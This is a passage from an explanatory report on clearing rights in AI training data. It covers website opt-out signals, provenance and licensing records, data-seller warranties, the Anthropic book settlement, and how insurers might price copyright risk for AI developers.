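A voice recording made for one product is an easier case. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr. The buyers told one that the recordings were for academic research and the other that they were for test radio scripts. According to the actors' lawsuit, the buyers worked for Lovo, a company that then sold clones of both voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract and under a state law on the commercial use of a person's voice. He dismissed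 their claim that the clones infringed copyright in the recordings, because that copyright doesn't cover imitations of the voice. A lawyer who checked only the copyright would have missed the claims that survived.

A film release makes this kind of dispute less likely because it ties consent to a project. The woman in the bar in the earlier example signs a release that gives her name, the film's title and what the producer may do with the footage. Such releases often allow the film to be shown in every medium "now known or hereafter devised", but they mostly concern that film and its advertising. If the producer later wants to sell the footage to a developer, a lawyer can compare the sale with the project named in the release and see that it is a new use. A lawyer can't make that comparison with a stock release, because it isn't tied to a project.

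California has required some of this precision for digital replicas since 2025. A contract term that lets a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement covering replicas. The rule doesn't apply to training that produces no replica.

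### Websites that refuse crawlers

Website operators use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, by name, which parts of the site to avoid. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of these files. It covers the nearly 4,000 websites that supplied the most text to three large collections built from Common Crawl, plus 10,000 chosen at random from the websites in those collections. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to reconstruct the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

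In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites that completely blocked at least one of the crawlers studied. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7% overall and 20% to 33% among the largest sources. Terms of service were much stricter, restricting crawling or AI use for about 45% of the text in C4, one of the collections.

These figures describe what the sites wanted in 2024. Common Crawl had collected the text of C4 in April 2019, so most of the refusals came years after the copying, and a developer who already had C4 could go on using it. Many refusals also missed some AI companies' crawlers. Among the largest C4 sources, sites with 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but sites with only 4.1% of the text blocked Meta's. Longpre and colleagues suspect that site operators couldn't keep up with the list of crawlers. Some websites (4.5%) blocked crawler names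 that Anthropic didn't recognize as its own, but not its real crawler.

Newer measurements give lower figures because they count websites rather than text, and small sites rarely opt out. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler in late summer 2025, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million German, Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian sites, most of them obscure, in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

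Lawenda also examined who had made the decision, by comparing each site's file with the files that web platforms generate automatically. A single template from the shop-building platform Shoptet, which allows search engines and refuses AI training by default, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Without that template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. On platforms that refuse training by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the refusal, but where owners had to switch it on, as on Squarespace, at most 2.1% did. A Czech shopkeeper on Shoptet can therefore have refused AI training without ever opening the settings page.

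EU courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own decision. They also differ on what makes an opt-out valid. Lawenda cites an Amsterdam court that found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, and a Budapest court that accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable opt-out in a case about a search engine. This matters to developers because the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect valid opt-outs. In the United States, robots.txt is mainly a request, although a site's terms of service may be enforceable as a contract.

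### One signal for several companies

In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a shared signal for AI training preferences. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes a robots.txt entry that names a purpose, AI training, where a crawler's name would normally go, so site operators would no longer need to know every crawler. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and promises support "in the coming months". *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started to adopt the signal, that Google plans to do so in 2027 and that Meta has made no commitment.

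Kelley, who works at Anthropic, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a proposal, and Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that this one has no official status. The IETF's working group has spent nearly two years on the subject, and its August 2026 draft carries a warning that the contents do not reflect consensus. Cooper thinks the shared signal may become the standard in practice anyway, because the companies behind it are so large.

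The signal won't mean the same thing at every company. OpenAI applies it to training, while *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, in which a model looks up web pages while answering a question. Microsoft is retiring two older opt-out tags in early 2027, so a site that relies on them will lose its opt-out unless the operator switches to the new signal. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, told reporters that the companies hadn't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. That seems the most serious gap, because a developer could honor the signal with its own crawler and still get the same page from someone else.

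Copies of the same work can carry conflicting signals on different sites. Suppose a photographer's own website refuses AI training, the agency's website has no signal, and a fan has copied the picture to a blog whose robots.txt allows training. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the IETF working group's draft, proposes that the most restrictive signal should apply unless some other agreement settles the conflict. Under this rule, a developer who had seen all three sites would have to record a refusal, but one who had seen only the blog would record a permission that the fan had no right to give. In the EU, the photographer could argue that the reservation on their website applies to the work wherever it appears, but a crawler on the blog has no practical way to find that reservation.

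### Attaching terms to each work

The computer scientist John Collomosse described this weakness to a House of Lords committee in December 2025. He called for signals attached to the work itself, to complement those set for a website (Communications and Digital Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2025). He had already helped to design such a system in *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025), which proposes a framework for authenticity, rights and compensation (ARC).

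The photographer would first attach a signed record to the picture, using the existing C2PA standard. The record shows how the picture was made and edited, and anyone can detect later tampering. Social media sites often strip such records from files, so a registry keeps a copy. A developer who finds the picture without its record on the fan's blog can look up the record by computing a fingerprint from the picture's appearance or reading an invisible watermark.

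In the second phase, the photographer attaches a license that software can read. It might allow training for two years at a stated price. A registry would record each license granted and any later change or revocation. Finally, the developer could pay automatically each time it used the picture or a model produced an image influenced by it.

Balan and colleagues found no existing system that delivered all of this plan. EKILA, their earlier project, came closest. It traces a generated image to similar training images and pays their owners, but similarity doesn't prove that those images influenced the result. Methods that test for influence don't yet work on billions of images.

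Fingerprints can also match the wrong picture, which could lead a developer to rely on permission from someone who has no rights in the picture being used. One international standard uses a method with 64-bit codes, and Balan and colleagues calculate a 50% chance that at least two of five billion images would share a code by accident. One such pair in a collection the size of LAION's would do little harm, but the number of accidental pairs grows with the square of the collection's size, to about 27,000 for a trillion images. The method also confuses pictures that look alike, which is probably the bigger problem in practice.

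Another weakness is that many of these systems identify an owner by a cryptocurrency wallet address, which doesn't show that the wallet's holder took the photograph. Someone who steals a picture could register it before the photographer does and sign a license that looks valid. The framework is also built around rights holders, so it would need an additional record to show whether the woman in the picture had agreed. Nobody has yet tested in real use whether a business could operate with it.

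### Should developers ask again?

People who gave broad permission before AI training existed could not have included its value in their price. A woman who was paid $200 to model for a photo shoot in 2010 was selling the use of those pictures, and she had no reason to think about software that might generate new pictures of someone like her. The new product may also compete with the person who made it possible, as a cloned voice does with a voice actor. Withdrawing consent after training does little, so the only good time to ask for it is before training.

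The opposing argument is that phrases such as "any purpose" and "media not yet invented" are meant to cover unforeseen uses, and buyers pay for that certainty. If each new technology required new consent, a 1960 film could not have moved to video or streaming until someone had found every actor or their heirs. For web-scale datasets, asking again would mostly mean not using the material, because most of the people asked would never answer. A single photograph among billions also usually has little effect on a model.

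Both arguments are sound for some uses. The first argument is much stronger when a product imitates an identifiable person, because that person can lose work to it and a broad old release may not satisfy newer laws. A developer building a voice product should ask for consent again, even if the old contract allows the use. The second is stronger for a general image model trained on agency pictures with any-purpose releases, if the developer has tested whether the model can reproduce the people pictured. It does not apply to a developer who scraped the same pictures from the web, because the woman and the photographer granted their broad rights to an agency and its customers.

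## What a rights file for a dataset would need

A developer who has asked for permission has to keep the answers in a form that a lawyer or an insurer can check. The table shows what the film producer's file would look like for a dataset. The last column uses the stock photograph from earlier, but in this version a developer licensed it from the agency instead of scraping it.

| Part of the file | For a film | For the photograph |
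| --- | --- | --- |
| Source record | Copyright report, notes on the script | Supplier or web address, date and country of copying, and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) |
| License text | Purchase agreement for the novel, music and clip licenses | The agency's full terms as they stood on that date, with any notices |
| Proof of the licensor's authority | Every transfer from the novelist to the producer | The photographer's contract with the agency, showing that the agency may license training |
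| Releases | Actors' contracts, releases from people on screen | The woman's release, and her consent to face scans if the law requires it |
| Scope of permitted use | Media, countries and years | Whether the developer may train, fine-tune, resell the data or keep a copy, and until when |
| Log of changes | Recorded transfers, updated clearance report | Later edits, removals and withdrawn permissions, and which models used which version |

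Software can save the first two items automatically when it copies the picture. Proof of authority takes more work, because the contract is between the photographer and the agency and may contain prices that neither wants to disclose. Dataset compilers seldom ask for this proof.

The log matters more than it does in film because a dataset keeps changing after people start to use it. When Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books, it stated that no part of two pirate libraries was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, quote the statement in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). A developer can safely make such a statement only if it knows which files went into which training run.

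### What existing formats can record

Engineers already have standard formats for much of this. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, began as a format for listing software components. Version 3.0, released in 2024, added a profile for datasets that can record where data came from, how it was collected and processed, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. SPDX also separates the declared license, which the supplier stated, from the concluded license, which the person writing the record determined after investigating. A lawyer can start with the entries where the two differ.

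CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, has covered datasets and models since 2023. It has fields for a dataset's owner and the details of a commercial license, including who granted it, who received it and when it expires. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, published provenance standards in 2024. They add details a film lawyer would look for, such as where the consent documents are and whether the data includes proprietary material.

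Together, these formats can record nearly everything in the table, but the entries can be false. If the agency listed training as a permitted use of a picture that it could license only to magazines, the record would be complete and machine-readable but wrong. A digital signature would prove only that the agency made the statement and that nobody had altered it since.

A compiler can improve on this by storing a checksum of each contract beside the license entry. The contract stays confidential, and if a dispute arises, a reviewer can confirm that the document produced is the one the compiler relied on, though the reviewer still has to read it to see what rights it grants.

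The main expense of a rights file would be finding out what to record for each work. Storage would be a minor concern, since at one kilobyte per work, records for five million works would take up only five gigabytes.

### Promises from data sellers

Some developers buy licensed data from intermediaries, which handle the paperwork. Protege arranges licenses for material such as film archives, audio and medical data. Troveo specializes in video, including unpublished footage from online creators. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for such footage.

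Sellers like these stand between many suppliers and a few large buyers. Their contracts with developers are mostly private, but licensing usually relies on a chain of promises. Each supplier warrants to the seller that it owns the footage and has releases from the people in it, and promises to indemnify the seller if that is false. The seller then makes similar promises to the developer. This arrangement is worth paying for because the developer has one company to sue instead of hundreds.

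The wording of a seller's warranty affects how much the developer can recover. A seller might warrant that it holds the rights, or only that it knows of no competing claim. A seller that was unaware of a competing claim has not breached the second warranty, so the developer would recover nothing under it. Sellers also commonly cap what they will pay, often at the fees they received.

Suppose a production company earns $24,000 by supplying a seller with 200 hours of video, cut into 8,000 clips, at $2 a minute. The seller adds the clips to a larger library and licenses the whole library to a developer for $3 million, with its indemnity capped at that amount. But the production company had already sold all its rights in the clips to a broadcaster, which had registered each clip separately and early enough to claim statutory damages. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, the developer owes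 the broadcaster $6 million. The seller pays $3 million, if it has that much, and the developer pays the rest. The seller can try to recover its loss from the production company, which earned only $24,000 from the deal and may no longer exist.

A data buyer could require the seller to have insurance, as film distributors do with producers, or hold back part of the price for a few years. It could also ask to see the suppliers' contracts. If the buyer in this example had read the production company's contracts before training, it might have found the earlier sale and left out the clips.

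Film archives have better paperwork than most data, but a studio that offers its archive for training still has to check whether its agreements with actors, composers and novelists allow this use.

### Indemnities from model vendors

The software company at the end of the chain usually has no access to the training data, so model vendors offer it legal protection instead. In September 2023 Microsoft said it would defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and pay any judgment or settlement. Google and OpenAI announced similar commitments within about two months. Google's covered claims about its own use of training data and, separately, claims about what a customer had generated.

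These promises have conditions. Microsoft required customers to leave its content filters on and not try to produce infringing material. OpenAI's business terms excluded cover for output if the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing, had altered it, or had disabled safety features. The conditions are reasonable, because the vendor can't control what customers type, but they mean that the customer has to keep its own records. To rely on the indemnity, a company may have to show, two years later, which filters were on and what the prompt was.

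Suppose the software company's app produces an image that closely resembles the agency photograph. If the company was paying for a vendor's model, left the filters on and typed an ordinary prompt, the vendor will probably handle the photographer's claim. It is less certain to handle the woman's claim, because many vendors' indemnities cover only intellectual property, and her claim would be about the use of her face. Film E&O insurance covers both kinds of claim in one policy.

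A company that downloads a free model usually gets no such protection. Meta's license for its Llama 3 models instead requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models.

A vendor's indemnity also gives customers less reason to ask about the data, and a customer with a good indemnity from a rich vendor can reasonably decide not to ask. That customer then relies on the vendor's ability to pay, much as the data buyer relied on the seller's, although the largest vendors can pay far more.

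### What a certificate covers

The nonprofit Fairly Trained certifies AI models whose developers don't rely on fair use or a similar exception. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, founded it in January 2024 after resigning from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work. All the training data must be licensed by contract, available under an open license that allows the use, in the public domain, or owned by the developer. The developer must also have a sound process for checking its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data it used in each training run.

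A developer applies by describing its data and procedures in writing, and Fairly Trained reviews the answers. This is closer to an E&O application than to an audit. The reviewers can notice that a developer has no license for half its data, or has never asked its suppliers where they got the data they supplied. They don't trace individual works back to their creators. A model trained on the agency photograph could be certified because the developer has a license from the agency and a checking procedure, even if the photographer never gave the agency the right to license it for training.

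The criteria are also limited to copyright, so they don't settle whether a person in a photograph agreed to this use of it, or whether the model can produce something too close to a work it was trained on. A developer that trained only on public-domain novels could be certified without a single contract, because it would need no licenses.

The certificate is still useful to customers because a developer that openly relies on scraping can't get it, and one that lied about using a pirate library would risk public exposure. But most of the first nine companies to receive it made music tools, and music has large catalogs with known owners. Their success doesn't show that a developer of a general chatbot could meet the same standard.

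### Tracing half a million books

The largest public test of title tracing for AI began after the copying. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers books it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The court had already held that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. To pay the owners, the authors' lawyers first had to find out which books Anthropic had and who owned the rights.

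Anthropic handed over about seven million files. According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*, the lawyers generally looked in each file's text and metadata for an ISBN, the number that identifies an edition of a book, or Amazon's equivalent. They matched the books to registrations at the US Copyright Office, added publisher and author names from commercial ISBN databases, and corrected some entries by hand. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser report that they and their experts spent thousands of hours on the works list.

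The resulting list had 482,460 works. The lawyers argue that it must be fairly complete, because Anthropic could have added about 17,000 more at no extra cost and didn't. That is decent evidence, since each added work would have freed Anthropic from another possible claim. But it only shows that neither side could easily find more books that met the strict rules.

To qualify for the settlement, a book had to have an ISBN or an Amazon number, and its owner had to have registered it within five years of publication and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that timely registration allows statutory damages, and that if a book is registered within five years, a court presumes that the facts on the certificate are true, including who owns the book. The lawyers could therefore use the certificate as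 evidence of ownership without collecting every contract behind it. But a film producer who relied on the certificate for the 1960 novel in the earlier example would have missed the daughter's renewal.

### The books left out

Many of the seven million files were duplicates. The district court's *Order on Class Certification* notes that neither side had systematically counted the overlap between the pirate libraries, but that Anthropic had based its damages estimate on five million unique works. If that figure is right, the list covers about a tenth of the books.

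The Authors Guild's guide for members, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), gives several reasons for the gap. Foreign editions often have no US registration, and many other books were registered too late or not at all. A short story in an anthology usually fell outside the settlement even if the anthology was on the list, because the publisher's registration normally covers the collection, not the individual stories.

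The publisher Macmillan admitted that it had failed to register some books, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) quotes the company's promise to pay those authors what they would have received. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports an objection that the lawyers had counted each registration number on the list as one work, even when it covered several books.

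The settlement didn't release claims over books not on the list. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the owners of those books can still sue, and that some people outside the settlement already have. A developer that built a rights file by the same rules would have entries only for the best-documented books.

### Finding the owners

To reach the owners, the administrator, a company that specializes in class actions, then collected addresses from writers' organizations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and web searches. According to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, letters or emails went to 594,945 potential owners. For 99.5% of the works, at least one notice did not come back as undeliverable.

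The court accepted an estimate of about $15 million for the administrator's expenses, or $31 for each listed work. At that rate, the same job for five million works would cost $155 million, not counting payments to owners. The actual cost would probably be higher, since the lawyers had already left out the books with the poorest records. Photographs would be even harder because they have no equivalent of an ISBN and most photographers never register their pictures.

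By April 16, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, an unusually high share for a class action. Four weeks earlier, they had claimed only 264,809 works, or about 54%, in 99,450 claims. Jane Friedman's *High claim rate in Anthropic lawsuit* puts the April total at 119,876 claims. The last 20,426 claims therefore added 175,681 works, nearly nine each, whereas the earlier claims had averaged fewer than three. The lawyers had said in March that they were still waiting for some of the largest claimants, so much of the increase probably came from publishers claiming whole catalogs.

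Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) cautions that nobody knows what share of authors filed a claim. Its *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports an objector's warning that publishers could account for most of the claimed works. A claimed work is one that someone asked to be paid for, and the claimant may not be the author.

### Dividing the money

Each claimed work earns the same amount, about $3,000. For trade and university press books, the default is half for the author and half for the publisher, so two co-authors would get about $750 each. A self-published author, or one whose publisher has returned the rights, gets the full amount. Textbooks have no default because their contracts vary too much.

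If the author and publisher both accept the default, neither has to produce a contract. This rule made it practical to pay for hundreds of thousands of books, but the high claim rate is not proof of good title, because the two sides can agree to split a payment without anyone examining who owns the rights.

The disagreements reveal more about the state of the records. In early September 2026 the administrator sent every claimant a summary of what the others had claimed for the same book. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) reports that some publishers had claimed 100% by mistake, and some literary agents had claimed a 15% commission, although agents own no rights in the books. It also reports that many educational publishers argued that the royalty rate should set the split, so an author with a 10% royalty would get 10%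 of the award.

Other disputes were about rights reversion, in which a publisher returns the rights to the author, typically after a book goes out of print. An author who believed this had happened claimed the whole award, while the publisher, whose records still showed an active contract, claimed half. The best evidence is a letter confirming the reversion, but many authors can't find one and some never had one. The Guild tells them to upload a signed statement of what they believe and to ask the publisher to withdraw its claim.

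The date of the reversion also matters. Anthropic finished downloading by August 10, 2022. If the rights reverted after that, the publisher may still be entitled to its share, because it held the rights when the copying took place. A rights file for training data would therefore need to date each change of ownership, since the current owner may not have held the rights when the developer copied the work.

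Claimants who disagree have 60 days, extended from 30, to reach an agreement. If they don't, the administrator tries to mediate, and if that fails, a special master appointed by the court makes a decision that nobody can appeal. The parties' contracts stay under seal. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the administrator holds back the money for a disputed work without delaying payment for other works.

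The first payments were due to go out in the week of November 23, 2026. Owners of undisputed works were to receive $2,203.56 per work, roughly 70% of the total, so the full payment would be about $3,150. The balance depends on Anthropic's last deposit, due within 30 days of its initial public offering in mid-November. Payments for disputed works will take longer.

Bloomsbury's first payment gives a rough idea of how many works the first round covered. The publisher has 14,087 titles on the list, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at $9.3 million. At half of $2,203.56 per title, that would pay for about 8,400 titles, or 60%. Some of the rest may be in dispute, but others may be unclaimed or have a different split, so the 60% is only a guide.

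### Why asking in advance is harder

Anthropic had already copied the books covered by the settlement, and their owners could collect about $3,000 by filling in a form, without permitting any new use. The settlement released only past claims, left claims over AI output untouched and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Even an author who would never license a book for training could take the money, so the 91.3% doesn't measure how many owners would agree to training if a developer asked them first.

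The owners of 41,970 listed works never filed a claim, but unless they opted out, they still gave up their right to sue Anthropic over the past downloads. A class action can bind owners who ignore the notice, but a license requires their agreement. If a developer wrote to the owners of five million books and heard nothing about 9% of them, it could not use those 450,000 books without relying on fair use or another exception. The share would presumably be larger if the developer offered less money than the settlement did.

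Paying $3,000 for each of five million books would cost $15 billion. Developers sometimes pay that much for books they particularly want. In 2024 HarperCollins asked some nonfiction authors to accept a three-year training license, reportedly worth $5,000 per title, with half going to the author. Although the publisher knew who the authors were and had current contracts with them, it still needed each one to opt in, and some publicly refused.

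### How many items to check

An outside reviewer can check only some of the works in a rights file that covers millions, no matter who assembles it. If a lawyer picks 300 works at random from a dataset of five million, examines the papers for each and finds no defects, the dataset could still contain many works with defective title.

If 1% of the dataset were defective, the chance of picking 300 sound works in a row at random would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At a defect rate of 2%, the chance falls to about 0.2%. So if all 300 sampled works are sound, the lawyer can say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is no more than about 1%, or 50,000 works in a set of five million.

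Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a sample has no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate is three divided by the number of items checked. Checking 3,000 works instead of 300 lowers the limit to 0.1%, which is still 5,000 works. To lower the limit to 100 works, the lawyer would have to check 150,000. At an assumed $200 per check, the three samples would cost $60,000, $600,000 and $30 million.

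The arithmetic also holds only if the lawyer recognizes every defect. If half of the defective works look sound because of unrecorded earlier sales or forged releases, a clean sample of 300 is still consistent with a defect rate as high as 2%, or 100,000 works. To find these hidden defects, the lawyer would need better evidence for each work, such as the underlying contracts, rather than a larger sample.

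Defects in training data also tend to cluster by source. A supplier that lacks the right to license works for training lacks it for its whole catalog, and a compiler who misreads one license mislabels everything under it. The 1% limit still holds if the lawyer samples at random from the whole dataset, but it applies only to the dataset as a whole. The lawyer can easily miss a small supplier whose works are all defective.

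Suppose 40 suppliers provided the five million works, and one of them had no right to license any of the 10,000 works it provided, which make up 0.2% of the dataset. A random sample of 300 works has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. If the lawyer instead checks ten works from each supplier, 400 in all, the sample will include ten of them. Those 10,000 works may also have a single owner, who can bring one large lawsuit far more easily than 10,000 separate owners can bring small ones.

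Ten checks per supplier will find a catalog that is entirely bad but can miss scattered faults. Ten clean results rule out only defect rates above about 26% for that supplier. Lowering that limit to 1% for each of the 40 suppliers would take about 12,000 checks and cost $2.4 million. A sensible lawyer would read each supplier's main contract first, since one reading can reveal a defect in the whole catalog. After that, a photographer who sells only their own pictures needs a few checks, while an agency that collected work from thousands of people needs several hundred. To estimate the defect rate of the whole dataset, the lawyer has to weight each supplier's result by the number of works it provided.

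The method suits licensed data, where there is a list of suppliers. A web crawl can have millions of sources, too many to sample individually. A reviewer could group websites by hosting platform or license label and sample within each group. But unrelated blogs have no common contract to read, and finding no problems in ten of them would reveal little about the next one.

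## How insurers price copyright risk from AI

An insurer can estimate roughly how many works in a dataset have defective title by checking a sample of the title documents. To set a premium, it also has to estimate how often owners will sue, what a lost case will cost, and how many policyholders could lose at once. Film insurers can consult decades of their own claims, but an insurer of AI developers has only a few rulings, one very large settlement, and a statutory range of damages whose maximum is 200 times its minimum.

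### The parts of a premium

The largest part of a premium is usually the expected loss, the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost. The insurer adds its expenses, such as brokers' commissions and lawyers' fees for reading applications. It also adds a charge for capital, the money it holds for years with unusually many claims, because the investors who supply that money want a return. According to Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003), an insurer needs to know how likely losses of each size are to work out what bearing a risk will cost and to stay solvent while bearing it.

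Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 films for three years each. One film in a hundred draws a claim, and the average claim costs the insurer $130,000. These figures are invented to give a premium near the $2,500 that Beer and colleagues quote for film, so they illustrate how a premium is calculated and are not evidence about real claims.

The expected loss is 1% of $130,000, or $1,300 per film. The insurer expects ten claims but could be unlucky. If the claims are independent, there is less than one chance in 200 of more than 19, and one in 200 is a common standard for solvency (European regulators apply it to each year). The insurer therefore holds capital for nine extra claims, which comes to $1,170 per film. If investors want 10% a year for three years, the capital charge is $351. Expenses take 35% of the premium, so the other two parts have to fit into the remaining 65%:

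premium = ($1,300 + $351) ÷ 0.65 = $2,540

### What a lost case costs

US copyright law makes the size of a loss very hard to predict. A judge or jury can award statutory damages without proof that the copyright owner suffered a loss, and can set them anywhere from $750 to $30,000 for each work, however many copies the infringer made. The maximum rises to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, meaning that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility.

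A producer whose film uses one novel without a valid license faces statutory damages of at most $150,000, well within a $1 million policy. The copyright owner can instead claim actual damages and a share of the profits, which may be more. At the same maximum per book, statutory damages for the 482,460 books on the Anthropic settlement list could reach about $72 billion.

| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
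| --- | --- |
| $750, the normal minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,000, as in the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without willfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic settled for about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion from the company over more than 20,000 songs, or about $150,000 a song, which is the maximum. Plaintiffs usually start with high demands, so an insurer would not treat that figure as a forecast, but it can't rule it out.

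A verdict of willfulness that orders a developer to pay $150,000 a work could also end its insurance coverage, although many policies exclude willful violations only after a court's final decision and pay for the defense until then. The insurers' worst case for this list is therefore probably nearer $14.5 billion than $72.4 billion, but no insurer would sell a policy of either size.

### The same sum for a developer

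Suppose a model developer wants $300 million of cover for three years against claims over its training data. The underwriter, who decides whether to accept the risk and at what price, estimates a 10% chance that a loss will use up the whole policy, and ignores smaller losses. A successful case over 400,000 works would cause a loss that large at the minimum of $750 per work.

The expected loss is $30 million. If this is the only such policy the insurer sells, it has to be ready to pay all $300 million, so it needs another $270 million of capital. Investors charge $81 million over three years for that capital. Expenses grow more slowly than policy size, so this example puts them at 15% of the premium.

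| | One film | One developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | $1 million per claim | $300 million |
| Expected loss | $1,300 | $30 million |
| Capital charge | $351 | $81 million |
| Expenses | $889 | $20 million |
| Premium | $2,540 | $131 million |
| Premium as a share of the limit | 0.25% | 44% |

The developer's expected loss is a larger share of its limit than the film's, but most of the developer's premium is the capital charge. That charge is about a quarter of the expected loss for the film and 2.7 times the expected loss for the developer, because the insurer insures no other developers whose lower-than-expected losses could offset a large loss from this one.

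A real quote should be lower because thirty insurers could take $10 million each. Each would hold less extra capital, since a copyright ruling is unlikely to come in the same year as its worst hurricane losses. This works only if the insurers have not also covered the developer's competitors, who could lose money from the same ruling.

### A thousand films and a thousand customers

When one film's lawyer overlooks a copyright renewal, the mistake doesn't make a claim on the other 999 films more likely. The insurer can also make its results more predictable by selling more policies. With 1,000 films, the number of claims typically differs from the expected ten by about three, or 31%, while with 100,000 films it differs from the expected 1,000 by about 31, or 3%.

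Suppose instead that the insurer covers a thousand companies that build products on the same AI model. Each has a 1% chance of a $130,000 claim, like the films, but a single ruling about the model decides every case. The insurer then has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $130 million. The expected loss per company is still $1,300, but the insurer now needs about $129 million of capital instead of $1.2 million. Calculated the same way as before, the premium is $61,400, or 24 times the premium for a film. Selling more of these policies increases the possible loss without making it less likely.

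Real losses would fall between these extremes. The Third Circuit's decision in the Ross case binds federal trial judges in only three states, and some customers will have filtered their outputs better than others. Some will also have an indemnity from the model's vendor, but that concentrates the losses, since a thousand customers could send their claims to the same vendor and its insurers.

Romanosky and Robinson, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, call a ruling that suddenly exposes many companies to claims over something they had all been doing a "legal shock" (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider dependence on a few widely used models the only genuinely new insurance problem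 among those risks, and found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders. They also quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The same thing can happen without a court. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that approves an entire run of faulty products, so one mistake leads to thousands of identical claims.

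### Charging for unknown odds

So far we have assumed the underwriter knows the odds. In practice, one lawyer might put a developer's chance of losing at 2% and another at 18%. Economists call uncertainty about the probability itself "ambiguity". In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a group of researchers tested how insurance professionals price it.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, asked economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance both as buyers and as insurers. For unlikely losses, people in both roles priced insurance higher when the odds were vague. The effect shrank as losses became more likely, and at high probabilities buyers preferred vague odds. People pricing as insurers disliked vague odds more than buyers did. That gap could prevent a sale, because vague odds raise the insurer's price by more than they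 raise what the customer will pay.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, found the same aversion in surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (who insure insurers). Respondents seemed to start from the expected loss and adjust for the danger of insolvency, much as in the film calculation above.

Later surveys also found that insurers ask for higher premiums when the odds are vague than when they are well specified. Suppose, for illustration, that ambiguity adds half to the developer's premium. The price of $300 million of cover would rise from $131 million to about $196 million, and few companies would pay that. Insurers answering a survey aren't competing for a customer, though, so the surcharge in a real sale could be smaller.

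Part of the surcharge makes sense. Suppose the film insurer doesn't know whether 0.2% or 1.8% of films draw claims and thinks both rates are equally likely. The average is still 1%, but if the higher rate is right, it applies to every film the insurer covers. The one-in-200 outcome rises from 19 claims to about 28, the capital charge doubles, and the premium goes up by about a fifth, to $3,080.

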